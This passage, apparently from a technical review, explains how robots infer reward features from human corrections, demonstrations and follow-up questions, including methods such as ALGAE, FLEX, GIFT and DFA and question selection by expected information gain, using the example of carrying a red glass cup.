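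1. Learn weights for the current features from the person's demonstrations. At the start, the only feature is the distance to the goal.
2. Calculate the best motion under those weights.
3. Give a language model this motion, one of the demonstrations and a description of the scene, and ask for the one feature that best explains the difference.
4. Have the model write code that calculates the feature, add it to the list and go back to step 1. Stop when the best motion is close enough to the demonstration.

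In the kitchen, the robot's best motion has the cup at 90 cm, and she demonstrates 60 cm. The contrast shows that height matters, but not whether the glass or the colour is the reason, since both motions involve the same cup. The model has to infer that from its training text and the description of the scene, so the person who writes the description has a lot of influence. In ALGAE's coffee-cup tests, the prompt described the arm as carrying a fragile ceramic cup that might slip, which gave the model much more relevant information than "a red cup" would have.

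Peng and colleagues scored the robot's behaviour from 0 for the worst possible motion to 1 for the best. Across four preferences for a simulated arm, with either the goal or the relevant object in a new place, ALGAE scored between 0.53 and 0.93. Learning directly from the 97 numbers that described the scene gave scores of 0.31 to 0.44. A version that asked the language model for all the relevant features at once scored 0.45 to 0.59. Its lists tended to include many irrelevant features, so relying on the model's common sense alone produced overspecified rewards. ALGAE avoids this by adding a feature only when the existing ones fail to explain what the person did.

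ALGAE has two weaknesses that matter for the red cup. In the simulated experiments, the check for when to stop compared motions using the true features, which a robot in somebody's home wouldn't have. And ALGAE can only add features, so if red-height is already on the list, it stays there.

FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, can also broaden or remove features, so that its edits match the three kinds of fault the paper distinguishes. It starts from a verbal correction. Suppose the robot's features are distance to the goal and red-height, and the person says "careful, that's glass".

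- ADD asks the language model whether the current features can account for the correction. They can't, so the model names a new one, the height of the glass cup, and writes code for it.
- GENERALIZE asks for the intention behind the correction, then checks whether any feature should cover more objects that fit this intention. "Glass cup" might become "fragile object".
- MASK asks about each feature separately, whether the reward needs it, and drops red-height.

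ADD has to run before GENERALIZE, or the new feature would stay as narrow as the remark that prompted it. MASK runs last so that it is applied to the final features. Until ADD has run, red-height is the only feature that protects the glass cup, so there is some reason to keep it. Once ADD and GENERALIZE have run, red-height is redundant. A different order can produce the same list, but only by repeating some of the steps.

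The robot then learns each feature's weight, meaning how much it matters, from demonstrations. FLEX uses words only to decide which features matter, so "keep it even lower" would not directly change a weight.

The paper tested FLEX in small grid worlds, such as the kitchen with the hot stove, using corrections that required different operations. The table shows scores on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale. One alternative starts with an exhaustive list of features and masks the irrelevant ones, and another has the model rewrite the whole list in a single query.

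| Method | ADD needed | GENERALIZE needed | MASK needed | All three needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ALGAE | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Long list, then mask | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Single query | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

All four methods did worse when a feature was too narrow than when an irrelevant one was present. The single query got its lowest score when it only had to add a feature. FLEX and the single query used the same language model, GPT-4o, but FLEX scored higher because it split the job into small questions.

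In 105 separate trials of each operation, ADD still gave the wrong result in 8.6%, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one of them. Given the scores in the table, some errors must be harmless or get repaired by a later operation.

Because a person's corrections build up over time, the paper also tested sequences of five corrections in which the objects changed from one to the next. In one, a simulated user watches a robot carry coffee and tells it to go near a bowl, wrongly believing that the bowl matters. Next she tells it not to spill on her laptop. When the bowl and the laptop overlap, the two features conflict, and she tells the robot to ignore the bowl. Later the laptop is gone and she has to mention her phone, so the robot needs to broaden "laptop" to electronics. FLEX learned the right reward after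 one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

Twelve people then typed their own corrections for sequences like this. They rated FLEX above ALGAE for performing the task, understanding their intent and not changing what they wanted left alone. Between FLEX and the method with the long list, only the difference in understanding intent was statistically significant. The participants watched a simulated arm because some of the other methods moved it erratically. Their corrections also worked when the researchers later combined them with expert demonstrations on a real arm. The experimenters set conventional preferences in advance: keep coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from paper, and a bowling ball away from a wineglass.

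### Treating a new object as a familiar one

A robot that has learned a good reward for cups may still handle a china plate badly. GIFT, a method from Amin and colleagues, keeps the learned reward and changes its input. A language model compares the person's demonstrations with ordinary motions in the same scenes, such as the shortest path, and summarises the intention that would explain the difference. The model then classifies each new object as relevant or irrelevant to that intention. If the object is relevant, the robot scores the motion as though it were the matching object from training. Otherwise, the robot treats it as an irrelevant object. Positions and movements are left unchanged in both cases.

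Suppose the intention in the kitchen is "keep breakable things close to the floor". A china plate at 90 cm then gets the same score as the red glass cup at 90 cm, and a red plastic cup gets none of that cup's penalty. The plate is safe even if the learned reward has all its weight on red and none on glass, because the robot scores the plate as a red glass cup. GIFT doesn't repair an overspecified reward, but it can make the mistake harmless as long as every object goes through the translation and the model identifies the intention correctly.

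The intention matters because objects can be similar in many ways. Amin and colleagues describe a robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The new object that looks most like the paintbrush is a dish scrubber, and the one with the most similar name is a toothbrush. Modelling clay is the closest match if the aim is to pack art supplies, but it doesn't belong if the aim is to set aside painting supplies. In four simulated tasks with over 50 new objects, GIFT chose the better motion more often than methods that relied on similar looks or similar words, and it also worked on a real robot arm. A red glass cup probably looks most like a red plastic one, and treating the two alike is the mistake the woman is trying to prevent.

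### Common sense and the cup that was a gift

All of these methods rely on a language model's predictions of what people usually mean. That is reasonable for a cup over a stone floor, because a great deal of text describes glass breaking when it falls and hardly any links breaking to being red. The model should therefore favour material over colour even if she only says "careful with that".

Suppose the red cup was a present from her daughter, and she would be happy for the robot to carry all the other glasses at 90 cm. Her push and her "careful with that" would be the same as before, so the model would probably still answer "glass". *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that its reliance on common sense breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences, and Peng and colleagues say that ALGAE works only where the model's expectations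 agree with the behaviour the person wants. Neither paper measured how often this happens. A stronger model than GPT-4o would probably make fewer mistakes with masks and code, but it would still lack the information that the cup was a present.

Relying on a language model's common sense is a problem, though, only when the person wants something unusual and doesn't mention it. The preferences in the Masked IRL experiments included keeping a mug of coffee close to a laptop, which few people would want. That preference was explicit in the instruction, so the model only had to work out which parts of the scene the instruction referred to. A remark such as "Careful, my daughter gave me that" would give a language model most of the information it needs.

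Even then, the robot needs a way to represent the information. FLEX generalises using a list of properties supplied with each object. The laptop's list, for instance, contains "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic". If the cup's list contains "red", "glass" and "cup" but not "gift", none of the listed properties is right, and "red" may be the closest match in a house with one red cup. A feature for this particular cup would be better. ADD could create one, but GENERALIZE would then have to leave it unchanged.

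A robot that keeps track of the odds could recover from the wrong guess, though slowly, provided the person was in the room for each trip and the robot kept testing blue glass cups at 90 cm. Suppose the model's common sense amounts to odds of 45 to 1 for "glass" over "this one cup", and she catches 60% of unwanted trips. Each time the robot carries a blue glass cup high, her silence multiplies the odds by 0.4. After four such trips the odds are about even, and after five they favour "this one cup" by roughly 2 to 1. FLEX takes only the model's single best answer at each step, so it has no record that another explanation was possible and learns nothing from her silence.

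In this case the wrong rule still protects the gift, because the gift is made of glass. If her daughter had given her a red plastic cup, the push would have no good common-sense explanation. The model might infer that she was worried about spilling a drink, and the robot would then carry the cup low only when it was full.

### When the mask hides the right property

A mask can mistakenly keep red when only glass matters, or it can mistakenly hide glass. Keeping red is less serious, because the robot can still lower the weight on red when she corrects a red plastic cup. If the mask hides glass completely, no correction can put any weight on it. The robot then has to attribute every later push on a glass cup to height or colour, and she may have to correct the same cups repeatedly.

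How long a mistake lasts depends on the method. QuickLAP writes a new mask for every remark, so a mistake mainly affects one correction. Its effect on that correction is large, though. With V = 0.01 instead of 1, a push moves the weight on glass by 0.003 instead of 0.3. FLEX removes the feature from its list, and the robot then learns weights from demonstrations using only the remaining features. ADD can bring the feature back, but only after she says something that calls for it.

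Masked IRL tolerates mask errors better because its mask only adds a penalty for using the features marked irrelevant. Suppose the mask wrongly marks glass as irrelevant, and she demonstrates many trips with glass cups low and plastic cups high. A network that ignores glass will fit those trips badly, and with enough of them the bad fit outweighs the penalty, so the network learns to use glass. Hwang and colleagues also tried the stricter approach of setting every masked number to zero, which removes the information entirely. This worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from the language model, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, probably because the network couldn't use the extra data to recover what the mask had removed.

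A robot should therefore hide a property only when the remark is clear. After "careful, that's glass", it can reasonably hide colour. After "careful!", it should keep both properties and wait for more evidence, or ask the person whether colour matters.

### "Mind the red cup"

A person's words can also overspecify. Suppose she calls out "mind the red cup" while the robot is carrying the red glass cup past a blue one. She may have said "red" only to identify the cup, not to explain why it needs care. If the robot takes the color as the reason, it learns an irrelevant property from her words.

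With the same illustrative numbers, QuickLAP would move the weight on red-height to −0.78 and leave the other two at −0.003. The robot would then gain almost nothing by carrying a blue glass cup low, compared with 0.18 points after the push alone, but it would gain 0.24 points by carrying a red plastic cup low. Her remark would have made the robot worse at protecting glass than if she had said nothing.

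The block-stacking program would have made the same mistake, because every colour word in its world belonged to a rule. The simulated teacher could point to blocks, so it didn't need to identify them by colour. FLEX has a better chance of avoiding the mistake. If ADD creates a feature for the height of the red cup, GENERALIZE tries to identify the intention behind the remark and could replace "red cup" with "fragile object". But this again depends on common sense, and it would give the wrong answer in a household where the red cups are the precious ones. The paper's tabletop scenes don't test this, because each has one laptop, one phone or one wineglass, so nobody needs to specify a colour.

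The robot could consider whether she needed to say "red". Suppose that before she speaks, it puts the odds at 9 to 1 that she cares about glass rather than red. If she is across the room and there is a blue cup nearby, she might say "red" 60% of the time if she cares about glass and 90% if she cares about red, so the odds drop only to 6 to 1. Now suppose her hand is on the arm and no other cup is in sight. "Mind the cup" would have been enough, so she might say "red" only 10% of the time if she cares about glass, and still 90% if she cares about red. The odds fall to even. The word would be weaker evidence from someone who mentions colours out of habit. At even odds, the robot shouldn't drop either property, and it would be better to carry both blue glass and red plastic cups low until it finds out which property she meant.

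## Kinds of follow-up question and what each answer reveals

If a robot can't tell from a push or a remark which property the woman meant, it can ask her. Suppose she silently pushes the red glass cup down, and the robot gives each of the four rules (glass, red, red glass and all cups) a probability of 25%. The table shows which rules remain after an honest answer to each of five questions.

| Question | If she answers | Rules that remain |
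|---|---|---|
| New case: "Should I carry this blue glass cup low too?" | Yes | Glass, all |
| | No | Red, red glass |
| Comparison question: "I can carry only one of these low. The blue glass or the red plastic?" | Blue glass | Glass, or a random pick under "all" or "red glass" |
| | Red plastic | Red, or a random pick under "all" or "red glass" |
| Feature question: "Was it the colour?" | Yes | Red, red glass |
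| | No | Glass, all |
| Open question: "Why?" | "It would smash" | Probably glass |
| Altered scene: a video of the same trip at 90 cm with the cup turned blue. "Is this all right?" | Yes | Red, red glass |
| | No | Glass, all |

The new case, the feature question and the altered scene all divide the four rules in the same way. A second question, about either a red plastic cup or the material, would leave only one rule.

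Follow-up questions differ in how many cases the answer covers. If a person says she wants the blue glass cup carried low, her answer doesn't cover green glass cups, whereas "no, not the colour" in answer to a feature question covers every colour. But she can answer a question about a specific cup even when the robot has no name for the property that matters. She only has to look at the cup, while a feature question makes her think about her reasons and an open question makes her put them into words.

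A comparison takes longer because she has to consider two options, and in the table it leaves more rules possible. But it can measure a trade-off. If the robot asks whether she would rather have the blue glass cup carried low by a long route or high by a short one, her answer shows how long a detour she would accept to keep the glass cup low.

### Which questions people ask, and which they find easy

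Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, began by studying the questions people ask when learning a task. Twelve people watched two video demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as stacking coloured discs in the order of a sandwich, and questioned the experimenter. Each person asked roughly 41 questions in 25 minutes. Of the questions, 82% were about a feature of the task, 14% were about whether an action was correct, and 4% were requests for another demonstration or a suggestion of what to do.

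The feature questions took four forms, which in the kitchen example would be "does the colour matter?" (28%), "does it have to be red?" (35%), "can it be blue?" (27%) and "which colours count?" (10%). The wording affects what the robot learns, since a "yes" to "can it be blue?" doesn't tell it whether green is acceptable. People also pointed, held things up or acted out a movement when asking 59% of their feature questions. A robot could do the same by holding up the red glass cup next to a blue one, which would help if it had no good word for the difference.

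In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink. After two demonstrations of each skill, Simon asked two scripted questions. For the cereal, it performed a new pouring movement and asked whether it could pour like that. For the salt, it moved its hand to an unusual starting point and asked for a demonstration from there. For the drink, it asked feature questions, such as whether it could pour from different heights.

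| | New case | Demonstration | Feature question |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who ranked it smartest | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| People who ranked it easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Average time to ask | 14.1 s | 7.4 s | 9.6 s |
| Average time to answer | 3.3 s | 24.1 s | 7.2 s |

Only the ranking for smartness was statistically significant. Answering a feature question took 4.1 seconds on average, excluding cases where the person didn't understand the question. Asking and answering together took about 17 seconds for a new case or a feature question and 31 for a demonstration.

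These impressions of the questions don't show which ones teach a robot most, because Simon learned nothing from the answers and each type of question was always paired with the same skill. Acting out a new case can also do damage, such as spilling the cereal, so a kitchen robot should ask before it lifts the cup.

### Showing her the same cup in another colour

Testing a new case requires a suitable cup, which the house may not have. A robot with a simulator or an image editor can instead show her an altered version of the trip. In FERRET (Ngui and colleagues), the person edits the scene. DFA, the method in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023), starts from a failure and has the robot's software do the editing.

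Suppose the robot has learned to protect red cups, and it carries a blue glass cup across the kitchen at 90 cm. DFA would proceed like this:

1. She demonstrates once how she wants that cup carried, at 60 cm.
2. The software looks for the smallest edit to the scene that would make the robot behave as she did. Turning the glass into plastic changes nothing. Turning the blue cup red brings the arm down to 60 cm.
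3. The robot shows her the failed trip and the altered one, and asks whether the colour should matter.
4. If she says it shouldn't, the software makes copies of her demonstration with the cup in every available colour and trains the robot on them.

The edit shows the user what rule the robot is following, so she doesn't have to guess what misled it. Her answer then gives evidence about her own rule. Peng and colleagues tested DFA on robots that turn images directly into actions without learning a reward, but the same question would suit a reward network.

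Without such help, people find it hard to identify the relevant properties. In a pilot study, five people tried to pick them from a list, and none did better than chance. Two picked too many because they didn't know how each property would affect the robot. The other three picked too few. For "put the object on the blue pan", they chose the colour of the target and left out its shape, because it didn't occur to them that the target could be anything but a pan.

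In the main study, 20 people each judged twelve failures in two navigation games and a simulated tabletop task. They first named the property they thought had caused the failure, then saw an altered scene and answered again. They were significantly more accurate with the altered scene in all three settings, and the gain was largest in the tabletop task, which had 29 possible shapes and 81 colours. Some of the gain may come from answering a second time.

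Once she has found what confused the robot, she also has to judge whether that property should matter. When the task did depend on the altered property, as in "go to the blue object", people recognised this 79% of the time. In the other 21%, the robot would have learned to ignore something important. The experimenters had told participants the goal, so these were not judgements about their own preferences.

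The method has practical limits too. The experimenters' software supplied the demonstrations and searched by trying every possible edit, which would take too long in a cluttered kitchen. The method also needs a failure to work from, so nothing prompts the search while the robot carries only the red glass cup, which it handles correctly.

### Asking which feature decided a comparison

Like a push, a comparison of two trips with the red glass cup can't separate glass from red. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, add a feature question after the comparison, asking which feature was most responsible for the person's choice. Their model of the answer resembles the Boltzmann model:

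P(she names feature f) = exp(β × |w_f × Δ_f|) / Σ exp(β × |w_i × Δ_i|)

Here w is a feature's weight, Δ is the difference in that feature between the two trips, and β measures how reliably she picks out the feature that contributed most. The sum runs over every feature on the robot's list.

In the earlier example of trips at 90 cm and 60 cm, glass-height and red-height each differ by 3 over ten steps. If only glass matters to her, with a weight of −1, and β is 1, she names glass with probability e³/(e³ + 1), or 95%. If only red matters, she names glass 5% of the time. Her choice of the low trip doesn't change the odds between glass and red, but her answer "glass" multiplies the odds in favor of glass by about 20.

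Basu and colleagues simulated people teaching a robot car to drive, with seven features such as speed and distance from other cars. Over up to 40 questions, the robot found the true reward faster when it also asked about features, even if the simulated person sometimes answered wrongly. In a small pilot with real people, participants compared options more reliably when they were also asked a feature question. The fitted value of β, which measures this reliability, rose from 1.6 to 5.65. When two options differ by half a point, that means people choose the better one 94% of the time instead of 69%. Part of the reason may be that the robot had picked options that were easier to compare because they differed in only a few features.

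Ten students then trained one car with 20 comparisons and another with 20 comparisons plus feature questions. On new roads, they preferred the second car's driving 74% of the time. The test somewhat favored feature questions, because the second car could be trained on up to 40 answers and the first on only 20. Still, the participants rated the feature questions as useful and said these questions made the comparisons easier.

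The students could skip a feature question, and in simulation skipping helped. For one true reward, letting the simulated person say "I don't know" when the features had contributed about equally raised the probability the robot gave to weights close to the truth from 0.6 to 0.8. But the probability fell to 0.23 when the robot also accounted for likely skips when choosing questions. Basu and colleagues suspect that the measure they used for choosing questions works badly with this model of skipping.

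In two papers from 2026, the robot names the feature it is uncertain about before the person responds. In Merker and colleagues' work, for example, the robot tells the person that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations. This helps distinguish a person who doesn't care about the distance from one who wasn't paying attention to it. If her earlier demonstrations passed the laptop at varying distances because she was concentrating on keeping the cup upright, the distances should become more consistent once she thinks about them. They will keep varying if she doesn't care. In a user study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than without guidance or after simply watching the robot.

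In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot keeps the explanation but asks for a comparison, which is less work than a demonstration. It then treats the answer as evidence about the named features alone. The explanations significantly improved the learned reward in the paper's user study, but they depend on the person following the instruction. Suppose the robot asks her to focus on colour and choose which cup should travel low, the blue glass one or the red plastic one. If she chooses the blue one because it is glass, the robot wrongly concludes that she wants blue cups carried low.

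### What she doesn't mention

If a person says the glass decided her choice, she also seems to imply that the colour didn't. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, turn this implication into training data. Their robot asks which of two examples the person prefers, which value she prefers for each feature, and which features mattered to her choice.

Suppose the robot can take one cup by the low route and offers her a red glass one and a blue plastic one. She picks the red glass cup. Let a cup's score be how much it needs the low route, with one weight for glass and another for red, both now positive. The loss for an answer is minus the logarithm of its probability under the Bradley–Terry model. The joint loss combines two such terms:

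joint loss = (1 − β) × comparison loss + β × feature loss

The comparison loss uses the cups' whole scores, while the feature loss uses one feature at a time. In the feature loss, her answer that glass needs the low route more than plastic does therefore affects only the weight for glass. The constant β (unrelated to the one in Basu and colleagues' model) balances the terms, and a value of 0.5 worked best.

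The last step is to swap the two cups' colours and keep her choice, because she mentioned glass and not colour. This gives the robot a second training pair, a blue glass cup and a red plastic one, and it assumes she would pick the blue glass cup. The table shows the losses for three possible sets of weights.

| Weights (glass, red) | Her choice of cup | "Glass over plastic" | Joint loss, β = 0.5 | Comparison loss on the swapped pair |
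|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| (1, 1) | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| (0, 2) | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 2.13 |

Her choice alone can't distinguish the three. The feature answer favours a larger weight on glass but doesn't affect the weight on red. Adding the swapped pair does, because the total comparison loss for the original and swapped pairs is lowest when the weight on red is zero, whatever the weight on glass.

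Each swap adds one pair, so if five unmentioned properties all differ between the two options, the method can add 31 pairs by swapping every combination of them. But it swaps only values that occur in the pair. If both options involve a red glass cup, there is no colour to swap, and she would have to compare cups of different colours. Peng and colleagues considered filling in every possible colour but chose this more cautious method, since a property may be irrelevant to one choice and matter in another.

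One experiment tested the method on imaginary mushrooms with six features, such as colour, smell and weight. One, three or all six of the features affected how good a mushroom was, and a simulated person answered every question perfectly. The full method needed fewer examples than plain comparisons to learn an accurate reward. Using only the feature-level comparisons or only the swaps also helped, but less. The advantage was largest when few features mattered, because there were more irrelevant features to rule out.

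The second task used human-written descriptions of flight preferences, such as wanting a particular airline and few stops. For each description, GPT-4 listed which of eight features were relevant. Over 20 sets of preferences, the method again beat plain comparisons, even though the descriptions were messy.

In the user study, 36 people each answered 30 questions about mushrooms. One group of twelve gave only comparisons, a second also gave feature-level answers, and a third gave both of these plus descriptions. The third group's data produced the best rewards, particularly when few features mattered. Its members didn't report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than the first group. Surprisingly, the second group did take longer than the first, even though it had less to do than the third. With twelve people in each group, some of this may be due to chance differences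 between groups.

None of these experiments tests whether people mention everything that matters to them. The simulated person was designed to do so. Participants in the user study were given a formula for a mushroom's tastiness and learned to calculate it, so they could see from it which features mattered. Someone using a robot at home has no such formula and may leave out whatever seems too obvious to say.

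Suppose the red glass cup was full and the blue plastic one was empty. She picks the red glass cup and says "it's glass". She doesn't mention fullness because she takes it for granted that full cups should travel low too. The robot swaps fullness along with colour and learns that an empty glass cup needs the low route more than a full plastic one, which is false if she worries more about spills than breakages.

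How much her silence reveals depends on how likely she would be to mention a property that mattered to her. Suppose there is a 20% chance that fullness matters to her. If she would mention it 80% of the time when it did, her silence lowers the chance to 5%. If she thinks it too obvious and would mention it only 10% of the time, the chance is still 18%. The method treats the chance as zero in both cases. It would be safer to give a swapped pair less weight when she might think the property too obvious to mention, or to ask about the pair before training on it.

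### Asking why

An open question lets the person bring up something the robot hasn't considered. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* describes a method, PLGA, that asks one only when a language model doesn't produce a clear explanation. PLGA looks for two demonstrations that differ in a way the instruction doesn't explain. In the kitchen, the instruction might be "take the cup to the cupboard", and the person might carry a glass cup low and a plastic one high. GPT-4 suggests preferences that could account for the difference and gives each a probability. The robot then calculates the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If the entropy is below 1.0, the robot accepts the most likely explanation. Otherwise, it asks the person to describe her preference.

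If GPT-4 gives 85% to "protect glass", 10% to "protect a gift" and 5% to "protect red things", the entropy is 0.75 bits and the robot doesn't ask. At 40%, 30% and 30%, the entropy is 1.57 bits and the robot asks. With only two explanations, the entropy can't exceed 1 bit. If GPT-4 suggests only glass and red, at 55% and 45%, the entropy is 0.99 bits and the robot goes ahead without asking, even though one explanation is barely more likely than the other. The robot also won't ask when GPT-4 gives a high probability to a wrong explanation, as it might for the cup from her daughter.

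The researchers chose the threshold after confirming that entropy was higher for personal preferences, such as a favourite food, than for conventional ones, such as not putting things on electronics. Twelve people then tried both describing a preference to the robot and correcting a list of features, and they found describing much less effort and less frustrating. Robots trained with their descriptions also did better than robots that relied on the model's guess. However, the researchers judged success by feature lists the same people wrote, and the DFA pilot gives some reason to doubt that people list the right features.

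A robot could also ask before it starts work. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making (2026)* has a language model interview the user about household preferences in a limited number of messages, then write them up as rules. The prompt's example of a good rule is "Always serve drinks cold, never hot". An interview could reveal preferences that no push would, but rules of this form can easily overgeneralise. For example, "I like that cup kept low" could become "always carry cups low". The user also may not think of glass and stone floors until she sees a glass 90 cm above a stone floor.

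People also answer when they have no preference. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning (2026)* uses a language model to simulate the user so that the robot can predict the answer to a question before asking it. If the simulated user has no strong preference, the prompt instructs it to pick an option, say that it is flexible, and list the other acceptable options. Real people may not mention that they are flexible, so the robot should offer "either is fine" as an answer to avoid treating a random pick as a preference.

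### Answers that mislead

A person can answer "why?" even if she doesn't know why she made a correction. Perhaps she pushed the robot's arm down because it looked too high, and when the robot asked why, she said "it's glass" because that was a sensible reason. What people say they prefer can also differ from what they choose. Basu and colleagues cite their earlier finding that people think they want a self-driving car to drive as they do, but actually want a more defensive one.

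A person is most likely to invent a reason when answering open questions and feature questions, because these ask for one. With new cases and comparisons, she only has to say what she wants done. The same is true of an altered scene if the robot asks "is this all right?", but not if it asks "should the colour matter?", as DFA does. A robot can also use a new case to check a reason she has given. If she says "it's glass" but is happy for the robot to carry the blue glass cup high, the robot should trust that choice more than her stated reason.

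She may also agree with whatever the robot suggests, out of politeness or to get back to what she was doing. Suppose the robot asks "was it the colour?" and she always says "yes" when it was, but also says "yes" 20% of the time when it wasn't. If the robot thought colour had a 50% chance of mattering, her "yes" raises that to 83%. If it started at 10%, her "yes" raises that only to 36%, so colour still probably doesn't matter. A "no" is much better evidence, because she has to contradict the robot to say it.

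Wording can reduce the problem. Cakmak and Thomaz noticed that people who ended a question with "right?" strongly expected a "yes", and a robot that did the same would presumably hear "yes" more often. The questions "Should I carry this one high or low?" and "Why?" contain no suggestion to agree with. A comparison is also fairly safe, as long as the robot doesn't reveal which option it expects her to choose.

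A wrong answer is hardest to detect when the question leaves out the true reason. Suppose a user pushed the red glass cup down because it was full. The robot asks whether the colour or the material mattered, and she says "the material" because that seems closer. The feature question in Basu and colleagues' study has this weakness, since the answer must come from the robot's list. Answering "I don't know" doesn't solve the problem, because she does know the reason. Participants in the DFA study could at least answer that none of the listed properties was the cause.

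Asking about a new case can fail in the same way. Suppose the robot holds up an empty blue glass cup and asks whether to carry it low. The user truthfully says no because the cup is empty, but the robot has considered only colour and material, so it concludes that colour matters. Something similar happened with the robot Simon. One participant approved the way it poured cereal, then wrote afterwards that this would work only with a full box. Of the 18 participants, 17 had answered that type of question with a plain yes or no.

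An altered scene makes the robot less likely to blame colour wrongly, because the software can turn the cup blue and leave it full. She would object to seeing the blue cup at 90 cm, so the robot would correctly rule out colour. She would also object to a full plastic cup, which would rule out material. The robot would then apply the correction to all cups, which is too broad but keeps the full ones low. To learn that fullness was the reason, it has to ask an open question, or add "something else" to its list and follow up with "what?".

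## Whether to ask, and which question to choose

Every question takes some of the woman's time, and she won't want to answer a dozen about one cup. So before asking anything, the robot needs to predict how much it would learn from each possible question and whether the answer would be worth the interruption.

### Measuring what an answer would teach

Expected information gain is the average drop in the robot's uncertainty that an answer will bring. The measure of uncertainty is again entropy, in bits:

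H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the rules the robot is considering and p is its belief in each. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose the robot's beliefs, after weighing up a push and a vague remark, are 40% for "glass", 20% for "red", 10% for "red glass" and 30% for "all cups". The entropy is 1.85 bits.

The robot could ask whether to carry a red plastic cup low. If she says yes, "red" and "all" remain, at 40% and 60%, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. If she says no, "glass" and "red glass" remain, at 80% and 20%, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. The two answers are equally likely, so the expected remaining entropy is 0.85 bits, an information gain of 1 bit.

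| Cup in the question | Rules that make her say "low" | Chance of "low" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red plastic | Red, all | 50% | 1 bit |
| Blue glass | Glass, all | 70% | 0.88 bits |
| Blue plastic | All | 30% | 0.88 bits |
| Another red glass | All four | 100% | 0 |

After each answer, the robot has to recalculate how much information each remaining question would add. Asking about either blue cup would initially be equally informative, but after the robot has asked about red plastic, blue glass would add 0.85 bits and blue plastic only 0.49. The answers about red plastic and blue glass together identify the rule. An ideal answer to "why?" would also identify it, providing all 1.85 bits with one question, though real answers often provide less.

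People also make mistakes. An equivalent formula for the gain shows what their mistakes do to it:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | rule)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what she will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her rule. If she always answers correctly, the second term is zero. If one answer in ten is wrong, it is 0.469 bits, and the gain from the red plastic question falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits. For blue glass, the chance that she says "low" becomes 66%, so the first term is 0.925 bits and the gain is 0.46 bits.

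### Questions a person can answer

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a robot generate its own comparison questions. The robot represents each possible set of reward weights as a point in a space, and looks for the pair of motions whose comparison should remove the largest volume of that space. In a simulated driving task, the robot learned the desired reward faster this way than with methods that didn't involve actively choosing questions.

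Volume removal is a poor measure of how useful a question is to the robot. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that a question offering the person two identical motions gets the highest possible score. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers, so it is highest when the robot thinks both answers are equally likely, for whatever reason. If she has to choose between two identical trips with the red glass cup, she picks at random and the question scores 0.5. The question about the blue glass cup scores only 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42, so a robot that strictly followed the score would ask about the identical trips, even though the answer would teach it nothing.

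In practice, the method works because the search for the best pair usually stops before it reaches two identical motions. But it can stop at two motions that nobody can tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Expected information gain avoids such questions because, when she can only guess, its second term is 1 bit and cancels the first.

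Bıyık and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing questions in four simulated tasks, with 100 randomly drawn rewards, and learning was faster with information gain in all four. They then tested both methods with people. Fifteen did two simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object into baskets, and 12 worked with a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half from each method, in random order. People rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

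These are good results for learning weights on a known list of features. The researchers gave the robot that list and asked participants to rank the features beforehand so that their answers would be consistent. Someone who has just ranked "distance from the obstacle" above "speed" is better prepared to answer than someone who has never thought about either.

In the same paper, the robot can subtract a cost from each question's information gain. One such cost is higher for pairs of motions that differ in several features than for pairs in which a single difference stands out. In the kitchen, this would favour comparing a red glass cup with a blue glass one rather than a blue plastic one, and her choice would be easier to interpret. The robot stops asking when no question's gain exceeds its cost. Stopping then is optimal because a later question can't, on average, provide more information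 than the best question available now.

Later work has mostly made the calculation faster or applied it to more complicated rewards. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) choose several questions at a time, so the person spends less time waiting for the robot to compute the next one. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) replace the weighted sum of features with a more flexible function.

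Choosing a question is harder with neural networks, because the robot has to estimate how answers would differ across many plausible networks, and training them all takes a lot of computation. Zhou and Biyik (2026) use a version of the Kalman filter to track uncertainty in a small number of directions around one trained network, in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. They can then use this uncertainty to draw as many plausible networks as they need. On standard simulated control tasks, their method needed no more comparisons than four alternative methods, often needed fewer, and ran much faster.

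### Information that changes nothing

Suppose the house has no plastic cups. The robot carries red glass cups low under every rule, so it only has to decide how to carry blue glass cups. Carrying one high when she wants it low gives a loss of 10 (in any convenient unit), and carrying one low needlessly gives a loss of 1. There is a 70% chance that she wants it low, so the expected loss is 7 for carrying it high and 0.3 for carrying it low, and the robot therefore carries it low.

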